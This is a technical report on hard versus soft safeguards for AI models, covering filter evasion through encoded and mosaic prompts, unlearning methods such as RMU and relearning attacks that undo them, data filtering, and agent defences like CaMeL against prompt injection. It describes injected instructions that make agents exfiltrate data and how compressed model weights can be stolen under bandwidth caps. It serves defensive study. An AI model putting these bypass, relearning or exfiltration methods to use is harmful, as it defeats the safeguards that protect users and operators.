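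Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot verify, though such a filter would block many harmless programs too. Proof-carrying code works this way, so Tegmark and Omohundro can rely on proofs even though no general checker exists.

A second argument covers text of limited length. If a harmful answer is still harmful when encoded, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can read, any text might be an encoded harmful answer. The filter would then have to allow everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 Turbo returned encoded unsafe answers that other models did not recognize as harmful. However, their strict result applies only to filters that read the answer alone. A filter that also reads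 the request may see the instructions for the code.

Users can also assemble something harmful from harmless parts, a method Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It combines functions with ordinary uses, such as encrypting files, and a user can ask for each function in a separate conversation. If a filter checks one conversation at a time, none of these conversations contains a reason to block it.

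Even if a filter allowed only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a capable model could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits a character, 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. An operator who looks at the whole account could notice this, although Glukhov and colleagues think filters with a wider view would remain vulnerable to less obvious combinations.

The attacker also has to know which parts to request and how to combine them. A model that writes every letter of the alphabet has not revealed a weapon design, because the person arranging the letters would already need to know it. The attack is most useful to people who already have most of the necessary skill, so filters may still stop novices.

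Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, using access controls to keep untrusted text away from sensitive tools and data. They also describe a stricter design that permits only approved inputs and outputs. An operator could in principle check every combination, but the model would become little more than a large lookup table.

None of these theorems proves that removing a capability works, and removal also has trouble with harm that can be assembled from harmless parts. To make a model unable to help with ransomware, for example, a developer would have to remove its knowledge of encryption and file handling, which ordinary software needs. Removal is more promising when the harm depends on specialized knowledge with few other uses, if the developer can remove that knowledge completely and the attacker cannot get it elsewhere.

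## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during training or try to remove it afterwards through unlearning, which is much cheaper because it does not require training a new model. But unlearning is a hard barrier only if the knowledge is gone, and a model that answers questions about a dangerous subject incorrectly may still contain that knowledge.

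Most research on removing dangerous knowledge uses a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which cost more than $200,000 to create. To avoid publishing a guide to making weapons, Li, Pan and colleagues asked about knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a step towards it. They also held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. The model they tested scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

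Each question has four choices, so random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A score in the forties may therefore reflect very little knowledge.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in the same 2024 paper. Newer methods exist, but researchers still use RMU for comparison, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

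A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU retrains the model so that dangerous text produces useless activations at one chosen layer, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

For a dangerous text of *n* tokens, the forget term is

*F* = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖²

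Here *h*(*t*) is the list of activations for token *t* at the chosen layer of the model being retrained. The vector **u** is a list of random numbers, scaled to length 1 and fixed throughout training. The number *c* sets the size of the target activations. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and Σ adds this up over all the tokens. Reducing *F* pushes the activations for every dangerous token towards the same meaningless target.

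For a harmless text of *n* tokens, the retain term is

*R* = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

where *h*₀(*t*) is the list of activations in the original model. Training minimizes *F* + *αR*, averaged over many texts, and *α* sets how strongly it protects harmless text.

This example uses lists of two numbers, though real ones hold thousands. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) used *c* = 7.5 and *α* = 1,200. If **u** is (0.6, 0.8), the target is (4.5, 6). A dangerous token with activations (0.5, 3) differs from the target by 4 and 3, so it adds 16 + 9 = 25 to the forget term. If retraining moves a harmless token from (1, 1) to (1, 1.5), the squared difference is 0.25, which becomes 300 when multiplied by *α*. Training can therefore change the activations for dangerous text a lot while keeping those for harmless text almost the same.

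The later layers receive activations they cannot use, so the model answers badly. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU is very sensitive to keywords. Once a dangerous concept appears in a prompt, the activations stay distorted for every token after it.

Li and colleagues took the dangerous text from biology papers and selected passages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the harmless text from Wikipedia. The method lowered the biology score of Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion weights, from 75.3% to 30.7%. The model's score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

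They also tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the attack that appends a string of characters to a request and repeatedly improves the string. On the original model, it extracted the answers to two test questions in under 50 steps. After unlearning, the model still produced gibberish at 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an Nvidia A100 chip.

RMU was less precise on neighbouring subjects. Scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, although scores on college biology and computer science held up. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than erase it, since they had changed only three layers. They did not require their method to withstand retraining, because a company that hosts a model can apply unlearning just before deployment.

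### The relearning test

A relearning test briefly retrains a model after unlearning to see whether the knowledge returns. Fast recovery suggests that the model still had the knowledge, but the simplest version of the test is ambiguous. It retrains the model on the forgotten facts, which might teach them again, and it is unclear how fast recovery must be to suggest that the knowledge was still there.

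Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. After applying unlearning to all of them, they retrained the model on 628 and tested it on 157 held-out facts. If the model recovered those 157, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

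They define complete removal as

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer to a question, *θ* is the model's original weights, and *U*(*θ*) is the weights after unlearning. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has worked, the final weights should look no different from what they would have been if the other year had been correct.

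Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model: RMU, training the model to give low probability to the true facts, and training it on false answers. They then retrained each unlearned model and the original in the same way. On facts from the model's initial training that were not in the retraining data, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy.

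A control experiment supports their interpretation. They invented people with random birthdays, then took a model that had never seen any of this data and retrained it on some of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the others, so the retraining itself taught it little about those.

Retraining recovered much less in one case, when Deeb and Roger first taught the birthdays to a model and then applied either of the two unlearning methods other than RMU. Tests that teach a model facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look better than it is, because dangerous knowledge normally comes from the initial training, and unlearning did badly on knowledge learned there.

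### Friction in disguise

RMU is easy to reverse because it distorts everything in a subject in much the same way, so undoing the distortion for a few hundred facts also undoes it for the rest. The knowledge stays in the weights, much as it does in a model trained to refuse, whose refusals can also be removed by brief retraining.

Someone might try to hide each fact separately. Deeb and Roger tested this by making a model forget some invented birthdays while keeping others of the same kind. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. They warn that a model might still contain hidden facts that their test would miss, for instance in different layers. A failed recovery is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

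Retraining can restore the removed knowledge even when the new data doesn't cover the dangerous subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the unlearning method RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, and the model's biology score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then trained it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed, and the score rose to 78.3%. A company adapting such a model for customer service could accidentally restore most of the dangerous knowledge.

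RMU is still useful on a hosted model, where outsiders cannot freely retrain the weights. Even there, it is friction by the test at the start of this report, because more effort of the same kind gets past it. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which hand-written jailbreaks recovered knowledge from an RMU model.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to make open-weight models tamper-resistant, meaning that a safeguard survives when someone retrains the model. One method, TAR, retrains the model during training as an attacker would, then adjusts the weights to make that retraining less effective. Another, circuit breaking, changes the model's activations on dangerous text so that they point at right angles to the original ones. RepNoise adds noise to the activations for harmful material.

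These defences have mostly failed when attackers varied their methods. Deeb and Roger tried many training settings against RepNoise and matched the accuracy they got by retraining the original model. They also note that TAR is vulnerable to a common form of retraining that adjusts only a small number of weights, as its developers had shown. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute, was delicate, and had damaged the model's fluency in earlier tests. They did test circuit breaking, which quickly stopped working when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

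According to a 2025 paper, attackers could consistently undo existing removal techniques within several hundred steps of retraining. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a small batch of text. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, so such a short delay adds almost nothing to an attacker's costs.

### Never learning it

O'Brien and colleagues had much more success by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. Each of their models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

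The filter works in two stages. A program first approves all documents that contain fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, which is more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. The process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the word list flags, about 8% of the documents.

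O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models withstood the attack for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Retraining on ordinary text did not restore the knowledge either, presumably because the models had little of it to begin with.

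The computing for this attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be the larger obstacle, since collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. That figure is speculative, and someone who had already collected the material could share it. Even so, having to pay to teach a model a subject is a different kind of obstacle from having to reword a prompt.

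Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects in which models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after toxic and harmful text was filtered out of their training data. They suspect the difference arises because a model can be rude without precise information, whereas a technical fact may appear in only a few documents. Filtering is therefore more promising for keeping a model from learning how to build a weapon than for making it generally unwilling to help with one.

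### Copying behaviour into a fresh model

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to use an existing model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

The researchers first showed why a model's behaviour is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another of the same size on English alone. They then retrained the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages, so it appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

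When Lee and colleagues instead started a student from random weights and trained it to match the same English-only teacher, it later learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. It had copied the teacher's behavior, but its weights held no earlier knowledge of Korean to recover.

This suggests a practical method, which is to apply unlearning to a model and then distil the result into a fresh one. To save computing, the developer can damage the old weights instead of discarding them:

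new starting weights = (1 − *a*) × unlearned weights + *a* × *b* × random noise

If *a* is 0, nothing changes. As *a* approaches 1, less of the old model remains and the student needs more training to recover its useful abilities. The number *b* sets the size of the noise and matters less.

At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did, while using 60% to 80% of the compute needed for a full retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. But these results come from models with 100 million parameters, 500-step attacks, and tasks such as forgetting Korean or multiplication.

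Lee and colleagues also applied a milder setting of their method to Gemma 2 2B, an existing model with about two billion weights. The model became more resistant to relearning biology and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the loss to the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could add unlearning at little extra cost.

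### Putting the knowledge where it can be cut out

A developer can also train a model to store its knowledge of a dangerous subject in known weights and then delete them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology articles from Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, and training on articles labelled as biology could change only that part. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the model would learn to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

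The main advantage of reserving weights for a dangerous subject, compared with filtering, is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses an article, training on it changes weights throughout the model. With reserved weights, even an unlabelled article on the subject mostly changes the weights that already handle that subject.

The researchers measured this by training a smaller model on English and Spanish and trying to isolate the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

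The model with its biology knowledge removed needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues had to retrain it on 92 million tokens of biology text to restore that knowledge, as many as they needed for a model trained without data on biology and related subjects. They tested how well the model predicted biology text because the model was too small to answer difficult questions.

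In October 2026, Jin and colleagues extended the idea to existing models a hundred times larger. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer, trained these on the dangerous subject, and trained the original experts on general text. Then they deleted the new experts and used a light version of RMU to clean up what remained. The developer can keep a full copy for approved users.

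Qwen3.5's biology score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, and its MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. More than half of the MMLU loss was in biology and health subjects. After the same 250 million tokens of ordinary training that undid RMU, the biology score had risen only to 42.8%.

This result is encouraging, but it does not measure resistance to attack. Jin and colleagues did the extra training with the dangerous experts still attached and deleted them afterwards, so anything those experts learned was deleted too. An attacker would instead train the released model on dangerous material, and that model has no such experts to absorb the new knowledge.

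The cleanup step, RMU, is another reason for caution. In Intern-S2, another of the three models tested, deleting the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. More than two-thirds of the reduction came from a method that retraining can reverse, which may be why this model's score rebounded furthest, to 55.0%.

| Method | Model size (weights) | Retraining tested | Developer's cost | General ability lost |
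|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion | Resisted 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text | Under 1% of training compute for the filter, plus a new model | None seen in unrelated subjects |
| Distillation after unlearning | 100 million | Resisted 500 steps about as well as filtering | 60% to 80% of the compute for full retraining | 4.88% on MMLU in a separate test with 2 billion weights |
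| Reserved weights | 254 million | 92 million tokens of biology restored the knowledge | 5% to 6% more compute, plus a new model | Slight, unless the developer pays for the extra compute |
| Removable experts | 35 billion | 250 million tokens of ordinary text, before deletion | Further training of an existing model | 5.2 points on MMLU |

### What removal leaves possible

The filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge that someone supplied in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the knowledge defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

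How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right document with a search tool could read it directly, so the model may add little. It could add more if the documents are scattered or hard to understand, because a model that lacks specialist knowledge may still be good at explaining a paper or combining several.

A model might also work out the missing knowledge. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as an exact year. It does not cover conclusions that follow from general chemistry, which a model could derive even after losing every document that stated them. Models become more likely to do this as they improve, and Bengio and colleagues report large gains in scientific reasoning from letting models work through intermediate steps. Removal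 should last longer for facts discovered by trial and error, such as the outcome of a particular laboratory experiment, because they are harder to derive.

The filtering experiments cannot establish how much of the removed knowledge a strong reasoner could reconstruct. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one answered about half of the biology questions correctly, and did not train them to follow instructions or reason at length.

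Skills are harder to remove than facts because they overlap more with useful abilities, as in the earlier example of ransomware. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* cites a measurement of this overlap in texts that researchers use for unlearning. Dangerous and harmless biology texts shared 5.5% of their two-word sequences, compared with 12.3% for cybersecurity texts. Shared phrases are only a rough sign of shared knowledge, but the difference is in the expected direction.

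Removing knowledge can also have surprising side effects. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%. Further training raised it to 69.9%. The team's general tests did not include programming, the ability most likely to be damaged. Li and colleagues chose not to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage. Removal also affects every user, so *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes granting access according to who is asking.

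### Measuring what it costs to restore

A low test score does not distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge, and a number of retraining steps means little without a comparison. A better measure is

restoration ratio = cost of restoring the ability ÷ cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it

A ratio near 0 means most of the knowledge is still in the weights. A ratio of 1 means the attacker gains nothing from the model's earlier training on the subject. The comparison is fair only if both models have similar general ability and end up equally good at the restored subject, and the attacker uses the best available method on each.

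The experiment by Shilov and colleagues nearly provides these numbers. They used a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. In the ratios below, the strictly filtered model stands in for one that never learned biology.

| Model | Biology tokens needed to regain normal performance | Restoration ratio |
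|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Reserved weights, deleted | 92 million | 1.00 |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 1.00 by definition |

By this measure, RMU saves the developer from retraining the model, but an attacker can restore the model's knowledge of biology with only a seventh of the work needed to teach it from scratch. The strictly filtered model had probably picked up some biology from other articles, so the true ratios may be slightly lower.

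The ratio shows whether a method removes knowledge, but the amount an attacker must spend also matters. Suppose that collecting material on a dangerous subject and training a model on it costs $50,000, and that a more capable model can learn the same subject from a tenth as much material. If both costs fall in proportion, the ratio stays at 1 while the attacker's cost drops to $5,000. Developers who claim to have removed an ability should therefore publish both the ratio and the attacker's cost, and measure them again when they build a more capable model.

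## Limiting permissions, network access and hardware

An AI agent can do serious harm without any dangerous knowledge. An email assistant that forwards private messages to a stranger uses the same abilities it needs for its job, so a developer can't simply remove those abilities. Instead, the developer can limit what the surrounding software, network and hardware allow, so that the limits hold regardless of the model's goals or inputs.

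### One email, three designs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The email comes from an attacker posing as a colleague. It gives a false address for Bob and contains a prompt injection, in this case an instruction to forward the user's password-reset emails to the attacker.

In the simplest design, one model reads everything and holds every permission. The harness joins the user's request and the email into one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which tokens carry the user's authority. If it follows the attacker's instruction, it has the tools to forward the emails.

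A developer can train the model to ignore such lines, or filter them out, but these measures are friction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, a classifier that screens what an agent reads. PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. But after another model rewrote the attacks over six rounds, knowing only how often each version worked, 28% of them succeeded.

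The second design divides the assistant in two. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) traces this approach to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its developers split it into a small monitor with powerful permissions and a process without them. An intruder who takes over the unprivileged process does not gain the monitor's permissions.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed a similar split. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model stores each answer under a name such as "address-1", which the privileged model can use without seeing the answer.

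This stops the attacker's instruction, because the only model that reads it cannot forward anything. But the quarantined model still has to get Bob's address from the email, which gives a false one. The privileged model then sends the reminder to the attacker. A reminder may be harmless, but the user could also have asked the assistant to send Bob a contract.

Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the request about Bob, the steps are:

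1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a plan as a short computer program. The program fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The privileged model does not see the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns its answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
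4. The interpreter attaches labels to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. Because the address came from an untrusted email, it is untrusted too.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might always allow fetching an email, but allow sending one only to a recipient the user already trusts.

The attacker's address is not among the user's trusted contacts, so the interpreter stops and prompts the user for approval. It would do the same if Bob really had a new address, and a user who approves by reflex would let the attack through.

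### What the plan guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which actions are possible and their order. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a new branch.

In the example, no wording of the email can make the assistant forward the password resets, because the plan has no step that does so. The plan is therefore a hard barrier against new actions. It holds even if the quarantined model follows every instruction from the attacker, because that model can only return a wrong answer.

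A wrong answer can still do a lot of damage. If a user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, the plan has to take the amount and account number from that file, and an attacker who can edit the file can change both. Because the user did ask for a payment, only the policy check can stop the altered one.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a related attack on agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Plans for these agents usually include a step for dealing with any cookie notice that appears. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. They call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses between steps that were already in the plan.

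CaMeL also treats the user's request as fully trusted. If someone tricks a user into pasting in a harmful instruction, as in Anthropic's credential exercise, CaMeL could include it in the plan, leaving the policy as the only protection. The policy is also the only protection if the privileged model behaves badly, because that model writes the plan.

Fokou's design assumes that an attacker may already control the model. The model can only propose actions. A validator that the model cannot modify checks each proposal, and a separate process carries out the approved ones. Fokou tested the validator by bypassing the model and sending it 280 attacks directly. It blocked all but three, with no false alarms. A stricter configuration blocked all 280.

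The separation in this design is a hard barrier, because the model cannot act by itself. The validator is partly friction, because it uses a classifier or another language model for cases that its fixed rules do not settle.

### Policies and labels

Much of CaMeL's protection depends on its policy. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that users have to specify and maintain the policy's rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through himself.

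Another problem with CaMeL, identified in *CaMeLoT* (2026), is that its policies judge one action at a time. For example, a rule that allows any payment under €50 would allow a hundred payments of €49. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about sequences of actions, which could limit the total paid.

The labels can also fail. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to label a variable that reveals a secret. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the user's bank balance is low. The interpreter labels the variable as secret when it makes that change. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so the variable has no secret label and the program can email it to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is high.

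An attacker cannot write CaMeL's plan, so this gap matters mainly if the privileged model writes such a program, by mistake or otherwise. Garby and colleagues built a replacement language that tracks labels on data. Using Lean, a program that checks proofs, they proved that secret or untrusted data cannot affect results that lack the matching label, except by preventing the program from finishing. An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks.

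### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Later tests support the claim about security but also show a large loss of usefulness.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system that chooses its actions one at a time, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

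Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. A milder defence called Progent restricts an agent's actions to a policy based on the user's request, and updates that policy as the agent works. It reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points, but rewritten attacks still succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini.

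CaMeL also lowered success rates in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design it. On 112 industrial tasks that require several agents to work together, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Those figures don't include the effect of policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any. Their version protects the plan but would let the assistant send Bob's contract to the false address. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

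Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem can add a step, while CaMeL can follow only the branches it planned. The difficulty is greatest when the user leaves the choice of action to untrusted text. For example, if a user asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, CaMeL cannot plan the actions because it has not yet read the list.

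These open-ended requests are also the most dangerous for an ordinary agent. When Ma and colleagues attacked an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini with a fixed set of injections, 87.5% of the attacks succeeded on such tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two groups of more specific tasks. Part of CaMeL's lost usefulness therefore comes from tasks that are hard to do safely by any method.

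Stronger models tend to lose less because they anticipate more of what could happen. *CapLite* (2026) describes a model with only 1.7 billion weights that failed to use a single tool in 30 attempts at one task under CaMeL.

Developers who adopt only the easier parts of the design may gain little security. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that derived a policy from the user's request and checked commands against it, but kept the agent's usual way of working instead of using an interpreter and a quarantined model. It produced no measurable improvement in security. That result applies only to this adaptation, but it suggests that a policy check alone is a poor substitute for keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

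### Extending the design in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but many systems now have agents that give work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. One agent read a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

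The first two agents correctly treated this instruction as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request as if it came from a user. The messaging agent wrote a plan with an extra step and emailed the details to the attacker.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate inputs. One is an instruction that may not contain anything from a tool, and the other is a set of values that the agent's planner cannot see. They tested it with 949 attacks on each of five models:

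| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but the attacks did not adapt to the model, so this is weak evidence that strong models no longer need such a design. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public contest in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

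Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents have to plan for many more possibilities, such as a window that is already open or a button that has moved. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts at each.

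Other researchers have tried to reduce the damage from wrong answers. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the quarantined model can return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. The system checks the answer against trusted evidence before using it. An attacker can still try to change a no to a yes, but cannot make the model return a sentence.

*APPA* (2026) deals with tasks that fail because a policy blocks an action. It gives the agent approved ways to recover and continue. Agents using it completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

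### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A developer can get some of the same protection without building an interpreter. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An attacker needs all three to steal data through prompt injection, because the agent has to read the attacker's instruction, get the data and send it out.

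Outside communication includes much more than email. An agent that can load a picture from the web can leak data by putting the stolen text in the web address it requests, because the attacker's server receives that address. A link can leak data in the same way if the user clicks it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session. Meta's third property also covers changing things, such as deleting a file or booking a hotel. The email assistant could follow the rule in several ways:

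| Property the assistant gives up | What the assistant can still do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Read and answer email from trusted senders only |
| Private data | Handle any email, but in a test account with nothing sensitive in it |
| Free communication | Read the whole inbox, but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft |

An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. It might first search the web without access to private data, then permanently disable its outside communication before opening internal files. An injection picked up on the web could still influence the agent, but the agent could not send the files out.

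If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check, but approval replaces the hard barrier with friction.

The rule deals only with the worst effects of prompt injection. A programming agent that reads nothing untrusted can still delete a company's database by mistake, and an assistant that cannot communicate with anyone else can still give its user a false summary. Meta therefore presents the rule as an addition to least privilege. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it may do there.

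### Cutting or narrowing the connection

The most direct way to stop an agent from communicating is to take away its network connection. This works well for a model that analyses confidential files on a single machine, but not for a hosted model, which has to send its answers to customers.

Operators of hosted models also have to protect the weights, since a thief could run them without any monitoring. An operator can make theft harder by capping how much data leaves its servers each second. Because weights are far larger than written answers, a cap can slow their theft without blocking the answers. Anthropic introduced preliminary caps in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights.

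Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Sending them at 10 megabits a second would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. At 100 kilobits a second, it would take 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years.

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights. Companies already compress models, but only to the point where they still run well. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They estimate that this makes the weights 16 to 100 times smaller:

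| What the thief sends | At 10 megabits a second | At 100 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 9.3 days | 2.5 years |
| Copy 16 times smaller | 14 hours | 58 days |
| Copy 100 times smaller | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |

The figure of 16 comes from an experiment on a small model, which lost little of its ability. The figure of 100 is less certain because it is based partly on how accurately the researchers could reconstruct the weights of larger models, and they did not fully test how well those models would work afterwards.

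Compression matters even more when the theft might be detected. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 1% and the cap is 100 kilobits a second, a thief sending the full weights has about one chance in 11,000 of succeeding. With a copy 16 times smaller the chance is 56%, and with one 100 times smaller it is 91%. A cap set without accounting for compression may therefore be far too loose.

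Operators can't always choose a tighter cap on outgoing data, because customers' answers have to fit under it too. A server capped at 100 kilobits a second can send about 12,500 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, each second. That is enough for about 40 customers at once if each receives 50 words a second. Such a cap might suit a research cluster with few outside users, but it could not support a popular chatbot, especially one that produces images or video.

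A cap on the speed of outgoing data is a hard barrier to stealing a model quickly, but it is only friction against a thief who can keep sending data until the whole model has been copied. A cap on the total data that could ever leave would be a hard barrier even to slow theft, but a service that answers customers would eventually reach it.

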